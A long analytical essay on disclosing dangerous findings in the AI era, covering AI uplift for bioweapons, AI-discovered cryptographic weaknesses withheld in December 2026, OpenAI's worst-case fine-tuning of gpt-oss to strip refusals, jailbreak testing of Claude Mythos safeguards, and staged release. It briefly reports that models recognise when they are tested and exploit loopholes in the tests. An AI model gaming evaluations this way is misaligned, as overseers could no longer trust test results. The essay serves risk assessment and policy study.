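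These findings conflict less than they seem to. The earlier studies tested weaker models on few participants, who may not have resembled the people of concern. A small study can easily miss a large effect. If 20% of people with only the internet completed a task and 40% of those with a model did, a trial with 20 people in each group would detect the difference less than a third of the time. The Anthropic result is also limited, because the company was testing its own products and used stand-in tasks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had paid for another study of novices, but no results had been reported when Bengio and colleagues wrote.

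All these results concern models from 2025 or earlier. Developers have since released much stronger ones, so an old finding of no effect is poor evidence about what a novice could do with a current model. Even in 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out the danger, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind took similar precautions with some of their models.

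Some experts still expect the physical work to stop most amateurs, since an AI model cannot provide equipment or restricted materials. Experts also disagree about whom AI helps most. If it mainly makes trained scientists faster, it increases what a small group can do, and that group could already use papers like Fouchier's. If it mainly helps novices, more people could use any published result, and the results that seemed safest to publish because few readers could apply them would most need to be reconsidered.

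Specialised models trained on biological data, which can design proteins and other molecules, raise a similar problem. One survey that Bengio and colleagues cite rated 23% of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those, or about one in seven of the best-performing tools, were fully open source. Another survey found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 tools. Chat interfaces are also making such tools easier to use for people without specialist training, although researchers have hardly measured how much difference this makes.

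Nobody can withdraw the older papers, but companies that make DNA can screen orders and refuse dangerous ones, which protects against misuse of a sequence whether it was published last week or in 2005. Bengio and colleagues also list better detection of outbreaks, measures to reduce the spread of disease indoors, and drugs that work against many viruses. These would help in a natural pandemic too, and governments can begin work on them without predicting which published result will become dangerous.

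## Withheld findings: the cryptographic weaknesses reported in December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding a discovery because the countermeasure is not ready, which is much the same reason that a journal withheld the botulinum sequence. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, the companies said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them, and it lets a computer check who sent them. The researchers made the discoveries in recent months while testing unreleased AI models.

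The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have existed for as long as the cryptographic methods. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and would not publish their own methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

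### What governments have confirmed

In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published on December 6, VandeHei (2026) reports that the companies and the Trump administration had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. VandeHei adds Google, "to a lesser extent", to the companies that reported unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken the encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. If that would take more computing power than anyone would use today, their belief is compatible with their assurance that there is no immediate threat.

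On December 2, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office publicly warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. They did not consider the threat immediate or widespread. The same day, the NSA separately urged the operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer methods, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call that evening.

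The Korea Times' *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears* (2026) describes the official assessments as conflicting, because the NSA also called the discoveries a significant threat. But a threat can be serious without being immediate, especially when preparing for it takes years. Investors were not reassured, and the price of bitcoin, which relies on cryptography to prove ownership, fell by as much as 14% the next day.

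On December 3, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The agency had made the request weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it. The NSA did not immediately respond to questions from the news agency AFP. AFP's story, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026), says the companies appeared to be continuing their tests. The companies' joint statement defended such testing and announced no pause. VandeHei reports that the administration asked for a pause but it is unclear whether every company agreed.

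Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also confirmed the discovery. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, the centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called it new and valid, and the centre said it concerned algorithms currently in use. Outside confirmation is useful evidence because AI companies benefit from appearing to have powerful models. But the centre relied at least partly on an NSA briefing, so it may not have checked the mathematics itself.

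Nobody has officially named the affected algorithms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the standards for civilian cryptography, issued one short statement without technical details. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) writes that, as he understands it, the people who know more are sworn to secrecy. If they spoke publicly, they could lose access to information about the most important event in their field during their careers.

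### What the announcement gave away

The secrecy is partial containment and could fail through a leak, theft or independent rediscovery. Staff at the companies and several government agencies know at least something about the findings. So does Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, who said he had been "briefed on something". Nobody has disclosed how many of these people know enough to reconstruct an attack.

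Rediscovery is probably the harder problem. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so the discoveries probably did not depend on one exceptional researcher or model. The companies also pointed out that there are laboratories outside the United States. Several teams with similar AI tools also found the PHP flaws within weeks of one another. The published lags between open and closed models give only a rough idea of how long other laboratories would need, because those estimates do not cover the unreleased models that Anthropic and OpenAI used.

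The announcement is what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because it may itself lead others to find the weaknesses sooner. Suppose a laboratory thinks that a search for such a weakness would cost $1 million and have a 1% chance of success. It would expect to spend $100 million per discovery. If the announcement persuades it that the chance is 25%, the expected cost falls to $4 million, although the mathematics is no easier.

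Outsiders began narrowing the possibilities within hours. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reported that the investor Nic Carter had offered two explanations for the NSA's warning. Either a laboratory had found a faster way for ordinary computers to solve the mathematical problems behind two older methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, or the NSA was worried about papers that Anthropic had published two days earlier on a newer method. On December 5, the companies said that the weaknesses had nothing to do with those papers. They meant to clear up a misunderstanding, but their statement also ruled out Carter's second explanation.

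Other evidence supports this. Prince told organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be vulnerable. According to the timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Google and Mozilla announced on December 3 that they were moving away from P-256, a common elliptic curve. None of this proves which method is weak, since governments had planned for years to replace both. A rival also learns less from it than it might seem, because RSA and elliptic curves were always the most valuable targets. A rival gains more from knowing that current AI models can make progress on methods that people have attacked for decades.

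A lack of publications can also hint that findings are being withheld. In October, Birch (2026) pointed out in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that cryptography was absent from a list of 376 mathematical papers that OpenAI had released. On November 25, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain the laboratories were withholding cryptographic discoveries.

A few days later, Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's forthcoming paper, accidentally leaked its title by posting a hash of it. A hash is a short code computed from a text. It is hard to reverse, but anyone can guess the text, compute the hash of their guess and check whether it matches the posted one. Hoskinson had not added random characters to the title before hashing it, which would have made guessing hopeless, and by the next morning someone had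 worked out the title.

The companies and agencies still had a good reason to say something. A software company can prepare a patch in secret with a few people, but replacing a cryptographic method requires work by nearly every organisation that uses it, and few would spend the money without knowing why. The day before the official warning, Prince said in an interview (Nolan, 2026, *‘This isn’t over’*) that any result threatening modern encryption would first have to go to critical parties, so that the world could prepare. Such private briefings can protect the largest networks, but not the many smaller organisations that would have to wait for a public announcement.

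In *How to Respond Not if but When*, Knodel (2026) wishes that commentators had waited for Anthropic to disclose its November papers instead of speculating. Some critics blamed Anthropic for the panic because it had kept those fairly harmless results secret for weeks. Both complaints have some merit. Rumours exaggerated the results, but outsiders could not know that until the papers appeared, and they are in the same position now with the withheld findings.

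### Whether to pause the research

The cryptographer Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, wants laboratories to be careful about what they disclose but opposes slowing the research. She accepts that they should coordinate with security agencies, particularly when others need time to assess a discovery and prepare. But she argues that people can trust modern cryptography largely because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break it. She also doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories, so a slowdown would not stop adversaries from making them.

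Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's article in their joint statement. All three have an interest in the outcome, since the companies want to keep developing their models and Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

The case for a pause is strongest for research into further attacks on methods that organisations already plan to abandon. Those organisations know what to install instead, and the replacement does not depend on the exact weakness. More research on the old methods would therefore add little to their defences, but it could turn a theoretical weakness into a practical attack that a spy could steal. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal such an attack, and notes that the laboratories police their own security. A laboratory can also resume paused research later, but it cannot undo a discovery.

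Goldwasser's point about adversaries does not fully answer this argument, because a pause can help by delaying them while organisations replace the old methods, even if it does not stop them for good. If a rival would need three years to develop an attack alone but could steal a finished one in a year, preventing the theft would delay the rival by two years. The delay would be only six months if the rival could develop the attack alone in 18 months.

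But a pause would also leave defenders with a poorer idea of how urgent the problem is. A bank might reasonably take five years to replace its equipment if an attack would cost billions of dollars, but not if it would cost a few thousand. Someone has to keep studying the weakness to know which is closer to the truth. A pause by two or three companies also would not bind anyone else.

The reported request would have preserved some of this research by leaving it to a small team. This would have limited the opportunities for theft but given more influence to the NSA, which also breaks foreign codes and once kept EternalBlue secret for years. Soghoian writes that much of the cryptography community sees the NSA as a malicious actor, but he considers it the most useful source of technical information in this case. VandeHei reports that the agency warned the public sooner than the companies had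 expected.

If only a trusted team did the research while the replacement methods were still tested openly, each side would get most of what it wants. This would work only if the agency shared what the team learned about how urgently the replacements are needed, and nobody has announced an arrangement that requires it to.

### Post-quantum cryptography

The countermeasure already exists because governments have spent years preparing for a different threat. Most secure connections begin with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key even if someone is listening. It relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, for example, a computer multiplies two large prime numbers, and an eavesdropper who sees only the product would have to work out the two primes.

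A large enough quantum computer could reverse the calculations behind both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, but nobody has built one yet. Post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers, replaces these calculations with others that, as far as anyone knows, are hard to reverse even for quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI said that NIST's post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses the companies found. Prince suggested that "post-AI" cryptography might be a better name.

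Two of the main standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and those used in cryptography have hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point closest to a given location is easy on a sheet of paper, but extremely hard in hundreds of dimensions without secret information about the grid.

These newer methods are also open to some doubt. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattices. One describes a quantum algorithm for some of the problems that the two standards rely on. The algorithm beats earlier methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses, and for keys in actual use it is far slower than existing attacks. Anthropic said the result still lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, whose regular patterns make the two standards efficient. The other three papers raised its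 confidence in lattices without such patterns.

More than 20 outside cryptographers reviewed the work and recommended continuing the migration. Stopping would leave people with older methods that a much smaller quantum computer could break. The cryptographers also encouraged hybrids, which combine two methods so that an attacker has to break both, and systems whose owners can replace a method quickly. A hybrid adds less protection if one of its methods is already weak. If the withheld findings concern RSA, for instance, combining RSA with a lattice method would eventually protect a message little better than the lattice method alone.

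Changing the method is harder than installing a patch because the computers at both ends of a connection must support the new method. Some devices also have cryptographic keys or checks built into their hardware. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports that the NSA told operators to list every place where they use cryptography and to plan to replace equipment they cannot update. The agency wants them to isolate and monitor that equipment until it is replaced.

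The main deadlines extend over about eight years:

| Who | What they should complete | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US national security agencies | Buy only quantum-resistant new systems | From January 1, 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Migrate their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Large British organisations | Prepare a migration plan | 2028 |
| US government | Protect key exchange in its most important systems | 2030 |
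| British organisations | Finish early migration | January 2031 |
| US government | Protect digital signatures in its most important systems | 2031 |
| US government and large British organisations | Finish migrating | 2035 |

The rule on new purchases comes from Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, which also reports that a June executive order moved the whole federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin's more detailed account gives 2030 and 2031 only for the most important systems, and 2035 for the rest. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own migration to take several more years, so they have shortened their schedule considerably. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that their critical systems will finish migrating even sooner.

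Whitehouse said that post-quantum methods already protect about 70% of internet traffic in Britain, but this figure doesn't account for how important the traffic's contents are. A few browser makers and network companies can upgrade a large share of web traffic at once, while an old payment terminal or a military radio may need new hardware.

### Messages that someone has already recorded

Migration protects only messages sent with the new method. An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it when an attack becomes practical. Specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". US agencies warned about it in NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023). According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA said in December 2026 that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information for this purpose.

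Someone who records an encrypted message today can read it in five years if they have learned to recover the key by then, but learning to forge signatures in five years won't let them deceive a computer that checked a signature today. This is a reason to replace key exchange before digital signatures, as the US deadlines require. Signatures that people will still rely on in five years, such as those that devices use to verify updates, also need early attention.

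The protection a migration can give depends on how long the secrets must last. Suppose an organisation's messages must each stay secret for ten years, its migration takes three years, and an attack on its current encryption becomes practical in five. A message sent today should stay secret until year ten, but an eavesdropper can read it from year five. A message sent just before the migration finishes should stay secret until year 13, so it is exposed for eight years.

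Older messages are at risk too. One that the organisation sent four years ago must stay secret for another six, and an eavesdropper can read it in five. Only messages more than five years old will have stopped being sensitive by the time the attack works. The exposed messages therefore cover a period of eight years, from five years ago to three years from now:

Years of exposed messages = years the secret must last + years until migration is complete − years until the attack is practical = 10 + 3 − 5 = 8

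Finishing the migration in one year instead of three would reduce this to six years. Even an instant migration would leave five, because it cannot protect messages already recorded. Delaying the attack by two years would also reduce it to six, so in this example a year gained by secrecy helps as much as a year gained by faster migration. If the messages only had to stay secret for two years, the result would be zero and the original three-year migration would be fast enough.

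The calculation assumes that someone recorded every message and can afford to decrypt them all. Eavesdroppers must have had access to the traffic and a reason to store it, which makes intelligence agencies a greater concern than ordinary criminals. If each decryption is expensive at first, eavesdroppers will also have to choose which messages to decrypt. But they can wait for decryption to get cheaper, and the organisation cannot find out what they recorded or make them delete it.

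The organisation can still change any passwords in the old messages, but not a patient's diagnosis or an informant's past identity. It might be able to move the informant to safety.

### The attacks Anthropic published in July

A little over four months before the joint statement, Anthropic had published two other cryptographic attacks in full. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), dated July 28, describes how a model called Claude Mythos Preview found them. One was an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. The other was an attack on a deliberately weakened version of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the widely used method for encrypting data once computers have agreed on a key.

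HAWK was a candidate in the third round of a NIST competition and had survived two years of expert review. Its security depends on a lattice problem. Researchers had already proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible, but they did not know whether anyone could find one efficiently. The model found one in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. According to Birch, this turns an impractical attack into one that takes a few hours on a single server.

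Larger versions of HAWK remained impractical to attack. Its designers could have restored the original level of security by doubling the key size, but small keys were a large part of its appeal. Birch reports that the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK from the competition.

The AES result was much further from a practical threat. AES-128, the version the model studied, scrambles data in ten rounds, and the attack works only when these are reduced to seven. Cryptographers study such weakened versions to estimate the full cipher's margin of safety. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one of its kind, but it still requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing. That would take about 1.3 million years at a billion billion messages a second.

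Anthropic considered publication acceptable because neither attack affected any system in use or required changes to production software. NIST had made HAWK public so that people could look for flaws before anyone adopted it. HAWK had no users who would need to migrate, and no eavesdropper had stored traffic that the attack could decrypt. Anthropic also told HAWK's designers in June, shared advance copies with government and industry, and timed its release to coincide with a notice on NIST's public mailing list.

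Publication also helped by keeping a weak method from becoming a standard, when it would have been far more expensive to replace. Outside researchers could run the HAWK attack and confirm that it recovered keys. The AES attack was harder to check. The model had found it in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

The July release did carry some risk, because it showed other laboratories that a model could do new work in cryptography for about $100,000, and how. At first the model would not search seriously for a better attack on AES because it treated the task as impossible, and a researcher had to keep prompting it to try. Anthropic published these prompts, along with a record of the model's reasoning at the key step. Anyone with a similar model could use the same approach on a method that people rely on. Anthropic recognised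 that this might happen, and asked in the same article how researchers should respond if a model found an attack with immediate consequences.

In their December statement, the companies give no date or condition for publishing the withheld methods. The botulinum journal had planned to publish once an antitoxin existed, but a similar rule would be risky here because recorded messages stay vulnerable after the migration ends. In the earlier example, if the companies published when the migration was complete in year three, and the attack became practical at once instead of in year five, recorded messages would be exposed for ten years instead of eight. To expose none of them, the companies would have to wait until year 13, when the last message sent under the old method no longer needed to be secret.

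## Deciding before release: OpenAI's gpt-oss models

Meta and Microsoft tried to recall model weights that were already public. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, knowing that it could not recall the weights afterward. It delayed the release twice. The first delay, in June, was unrelated to safety. Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as attributing it to "something unexpected and quite amazing".

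On July 11, about a week before the new launch date, Altman postponed the release again, this time without setting a date, so that staff could run more safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote, in a post quoted by Gizmodo. Aidan Clark, a research head at OpenAI, added, "This one can't be deprecated," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). A company can deprecate, or retire, a model that runs on its own servers.

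After a short second delay, OpenAI released the model in two sizes on August 5 (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). That month, its researchers also published the study that had helped the company decide whether to release the model.

### Testing the worst case

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the finished model refused unsafe requests. This rate reveals little about what an attacker could do, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could before its release.

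OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model but could not have built it from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model lost little of its general ability. They then used OpenAI's most effective training methods to make the model as capable as possible in biology and in cyberattacks. They kept the altered weights private and published only an outline of the method.

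They compared the results with those of OpenAI's o3, a closed model, and of open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The comparison with o3 indicated how dangerous gpt-oss was in absolute terms, and the one with open-weight models indicated how much its release would add to what was already available.

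In OpenAI's biology tests, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others. SecureBio, a nonprofit, ran further tests and found that it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. The altered model answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On most of the biology tests, some existing open-weight model scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss.

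Specialised training hardly improved the model's hacking. It scored below o3 on every cybersecurity test, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Failures usually had general causes, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not advance them significantly.

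The study could have understated or overstated the risk added by release. The researchers had limited training data and used simple software tools, so a patient attacker might get more out of the model than they did. Someone may also invent a better training method after the release, as DeepSeek did for existing Qwen and Llama models. On the other hand, the researchers did not retrain the rival open models in the same way, so they underestimated what attackers could already do and made gpt-oss's contribution look larger than it was. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and some had margins of error of several points, about as wide as the gap SecureBio found between gpt-oss and R1.

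The choice of o3 as the main comparison also matters because in July 2025 OpenAI had begun treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as having High capability in biology. A model that scored no better than o3 was therefore below the level OpenAI had just assigned to one of its own products.

### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

OpenAI's decision relied heavily on marginal risk, meaning the risk the release would add to what already existed. This is sensible to measure, because withholding a model protects nobody from an attacker who can download an equally useful one. But the result depends on the baseline. A model that adds a great deal to what an amateur could learn from a search engine may add almost nothing to what they could learn from the best open model already available. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes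 that developers need a shared baseline for such comparisons but often struggle to establish one.

The baseline also moves. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise OpenAI for comparing its model with a "moving target", using its own framework and without outside oversight. SecureBio and other outside groups tested the model or commented on the study, but they had no power to stop the release. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. Those models then became part of the baseline for later releases.

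Small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose every developer follows a rule that a release may raise the existing risk by at most 10%. After eight releases at that limit, the risk would be 2.1 times its original level, and after 20 it would be 6.7 times, although nobody had broken the rule. Only countermeasures could lower the baseline again. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

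An absolute limit would stop this accumulation, but only if no developer crossed it. Once one open-weight model is over the limit, the next developer can fairly say that holding back an equivalent model would achieve little. The limit would also seem unfair to whichever developer reached it first, since that developer's step might be no larger than those its rivals had already taken.

### Option value

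In the 1970s, economists studying land use worked out the general case for delaying irreversible decisions. A government that preserves a wild valley this year can still build on it next year, but it cannot restore the wilderness after building. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a separate article by Claude Henry the same year showed that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits misses this difference. According to a reading list from Syracuse University's Maxwell School, Arrow and Fisher found that irreversible development should go more slowly when the future value of what it destroys is uncertain.

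The government gains option value by keeping its choice open. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses the term "quasi-option value" for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. This requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, relates the idea to later work on business investment, in which a company may do better to wait than to build a factory that looks profitable today.

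To apply this to a model, suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing the weights would bring 10 units of benefit a year for three years, and that there is a 10% chance the model is dangerous and would cause a loss of 200 units. Releasing now would bring 30 units of benefit and an expected loss of 20, for an expected net benefit of 10, so on an ordinary comparison the developer should release.

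Now suppose that waiting a year would reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous. There is a 90% chance that it is safe, in which case the developer releases it and the public gets the two remaining years of benefit, or 20 units. If it is dangerous, the developer keeps it private and nothing is gained or lost. The expected value of waiting is therefore 18 units, 8 more than that of releasing now.

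The result changes if people can repair some of the damage. If they could undo half the loss, only 100 units would be permanent and the expected loss would fall to 10. Releasing now would then be worth 20, more than waiting is worth.

| Loss that nobody can undo | Value of releasing now | Value of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 18 |
| 120 | 18 | 18 |
| 100 | 20 | 18 |

The break-even loss is 120 because a 10% chance of losing 120 is an average loss of 12 units, the same as the average loss from waiting. Waiting gives up the first year's 10 units and has a 10% chance of giving up the other 20. In this example, a developer should therefore release at once if people could undo more than 40% of the damage, and wait if they could undo less.

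So the degree of irreversibility can change the decision even when the benefits, the probability of danger and the initial damage stay the same. Nobody could recall the weights in any row of the table, but the rows differ in how much of the harm people could repair afterwards. After a cyberattack, for example, people could restore files from backups. Deaths from a pandemic are permanent, so the case for delay is stronger for a model whose main danger is biological than for one that could cause an equally large but mostly repairable loss.

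### Learning while waiting

The example assumes that a year of waiting reveals the danger. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher similarly assumed that information about the consequences of development would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. An AI developer can learn some things about a model before releasing it, by running tests like OpenAI's and watching what people do with similar models. But it may learn other things only when many people use the model, including people with ideas that its testers never had.

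Suppose a year of waiting has a probability p of revealing the danger, if there is one, and the developer releases the model if it finds nothing. The value of waiting is then 18 × p. With p at 50%, waiting is worth 9, slightly less than releasing now. Waiting is the better choice only if p is above 56%. If only public use could reveal the danger, p would be zero and waiting would be worth nothing.

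There is reason to think that p is well below 100% for AI models. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Repeating weak tests during a long delay could therefore have little value. OpenAI's delay of less than four weeks was probably worthwhile only if staff used it to try something that could have changed the decision.

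Withholding a model can also do irreversible harm. The OECD notes that policy costs can be as irreversible as environmental damage, and mentions investment in fishing fleets, which owners cannot easily convert to other uses. A hospital that builds its systems around one company's closed model may find it too expensive to switch later, even if an open model becomes available. A security team that lacks a capable model during an attack may fail to stop a theft, and getting the model later will not undo it. In the example, releasing now would again be the better choice if a year's delay caused more than 8 units of lasting damage.

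Governments face the same difficulty, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", when they decide whether to restrict releases. Acting too early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Option value favours waiting before an irreversible step, and a law can also be hard to reverse. But a legislature can at least repeal a law that blocked a harmless model, whereas it cannot recall a harmful model after its release.

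### When any one developer can release

Many developers can each release a similar model, and a single release is enough to make it available to everyone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the resulting problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when each member of a group can take an action alone, based on their own judgement. The member who acts is likely to be the one who most underestimated the danger, so the group will take the action too often, even if every member means well.

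Suppose ten developers each hold a model that should stay private, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to release it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten keep their models private is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one releases. To reduce that chance to 5%, each developer's error rate would have to fall to roughly 0.5%.

The opposite mistake, withholding a safe model, does not accumulate in this way, because another developer can release an equivalent. The public loses the benefit only if every developer makes the same mistake. In practice, developers who use the same tests will tend to miss the same dangers, so it is less likely that only one of them will err and more likely that they all will.

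The curse weakens the case for one developer waiting alone. In the original example, a year of waiting reveals for certain whether the model is dangerous. If there is a 40% chance that someone else will release an equally dangerous model anyway, the expected harm from that release is 10% × 40% × 200, or 8 units. Waiting is then worth 10, no more than releasing now. The familiar defence that somebody else would have published soon rests on this reasoning. It can become self-fulfilling, because each developer that acts on it gives the others more reason to do the same.

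Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that members of such a group share what they know before acting and give weight to one another's judgement, so that one optimist does not decide for everyone. A developer that finds a danger during its year of waiting could warn its rivals, which would lower the 40%. Özcan and colleagues propose shared standards, with stricter conditions for releasing more capable models. Both remedies affect only the developers they reach, and a standard that binds American developers does not bind Alibaba. A warning may also show a malicious reader where to look.

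### Staged release

Developers have options between publishing a model's weights and keeping the model to themselves. The UK AI Security Institute describes a range from fully closed to fully open, and suggests in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that developers move through it in stages, watching the effects of each stage before starting the next. In economics, *Information and the concept of option value*, an article on irreversible development, similarly shows that some results from the all-or-nothing case need changing when people can develop a little at a time.

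In the example, the developer could offer the model only through its own servers for the first year. Suppose this brings 6 of the year's 10 units of benefit, has a 50% chance of exposing a danger that only use can reveal, and causes little harm because the developer can stop any misuse it sees. This option is worth 6 + 18 × 50%, or 15 units. Releasing now is worth 10, and keeping the model private for a year is worth nothing, because the developer would learn nothing.

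#### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic began the best-known staged release of 2026 on April 7. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, that had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic gave access to large companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a comparable tool. For many flaws that had not yet been fixed, Anthropic published only a hash of the details, so that it could later prove what it had known without revealing it early.

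Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create excitement about it. He still thought the restriction was a reasonable trade-off, partly because maintainers of widely used software were independently reporting that they had received many accurate, AI-generated bug reports.

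Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026) that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that it was admitting about 150 more organisations to the project. It expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. By June, checking, reporting and repairing flaws took longer than finding them, so giving more people access to the model would not by itself make the defenders ready in time.

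A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released the next version to the general public as Claude Fable 5. Separate AI systems screened for requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and passed them to a weaker model. Vetted users could get the same underlying model, called Mythos 5, without some of these restrictions. As Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted, the company had gone from giving only a handful of organisations access to releasing a public version in less than three months.

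Outsiders cannot easily assess Anthropic's reasons for moving to this stage. On June 2, it wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. On June 9, it said that its safeguards were now strong enough. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, though the UK AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out such techniques. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them widely.

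That plan depends on keeping the weights private. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government ordered the company on June 12 to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not practically sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Whether or not the order was justified, Anthropic could cut off access and later restore it, which OpenAI could not have done with gpt-oss.

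Anthropic has since widened access without publishing any weights. In October it created three levels of access for security professionals. The newest version, described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is again available in full only to vetted organisations. The public gets the same model with safeguards, under the name Fable 5.2.

#### Thinking Machines' proposal

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines, proposes opening access to a model in stages. A small group would first use the model on the company's servers, then the public would get monitored access, and eventually the developer might release the weights. At each stage the developer would choose "the most open option the evidence supports". A model that is too risky to release today might become safe to release later, once defenders have improved their systems.

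The proposal includes a stage that Anthropic's programme lacks, in which users would retrain the model for their own purposes while the weights stayed on the company's servers. The company could monitor these users and revoke their access. Thinking Machines sells a service of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in the idea, but the stage would also provide useful evidence about what would happen after release. Ordinary hosted use shows what people do while the safeguards are working, but an attacker with the weights would remove the safeguards. Letting vetted researchers retrain the model is therefore a better test.

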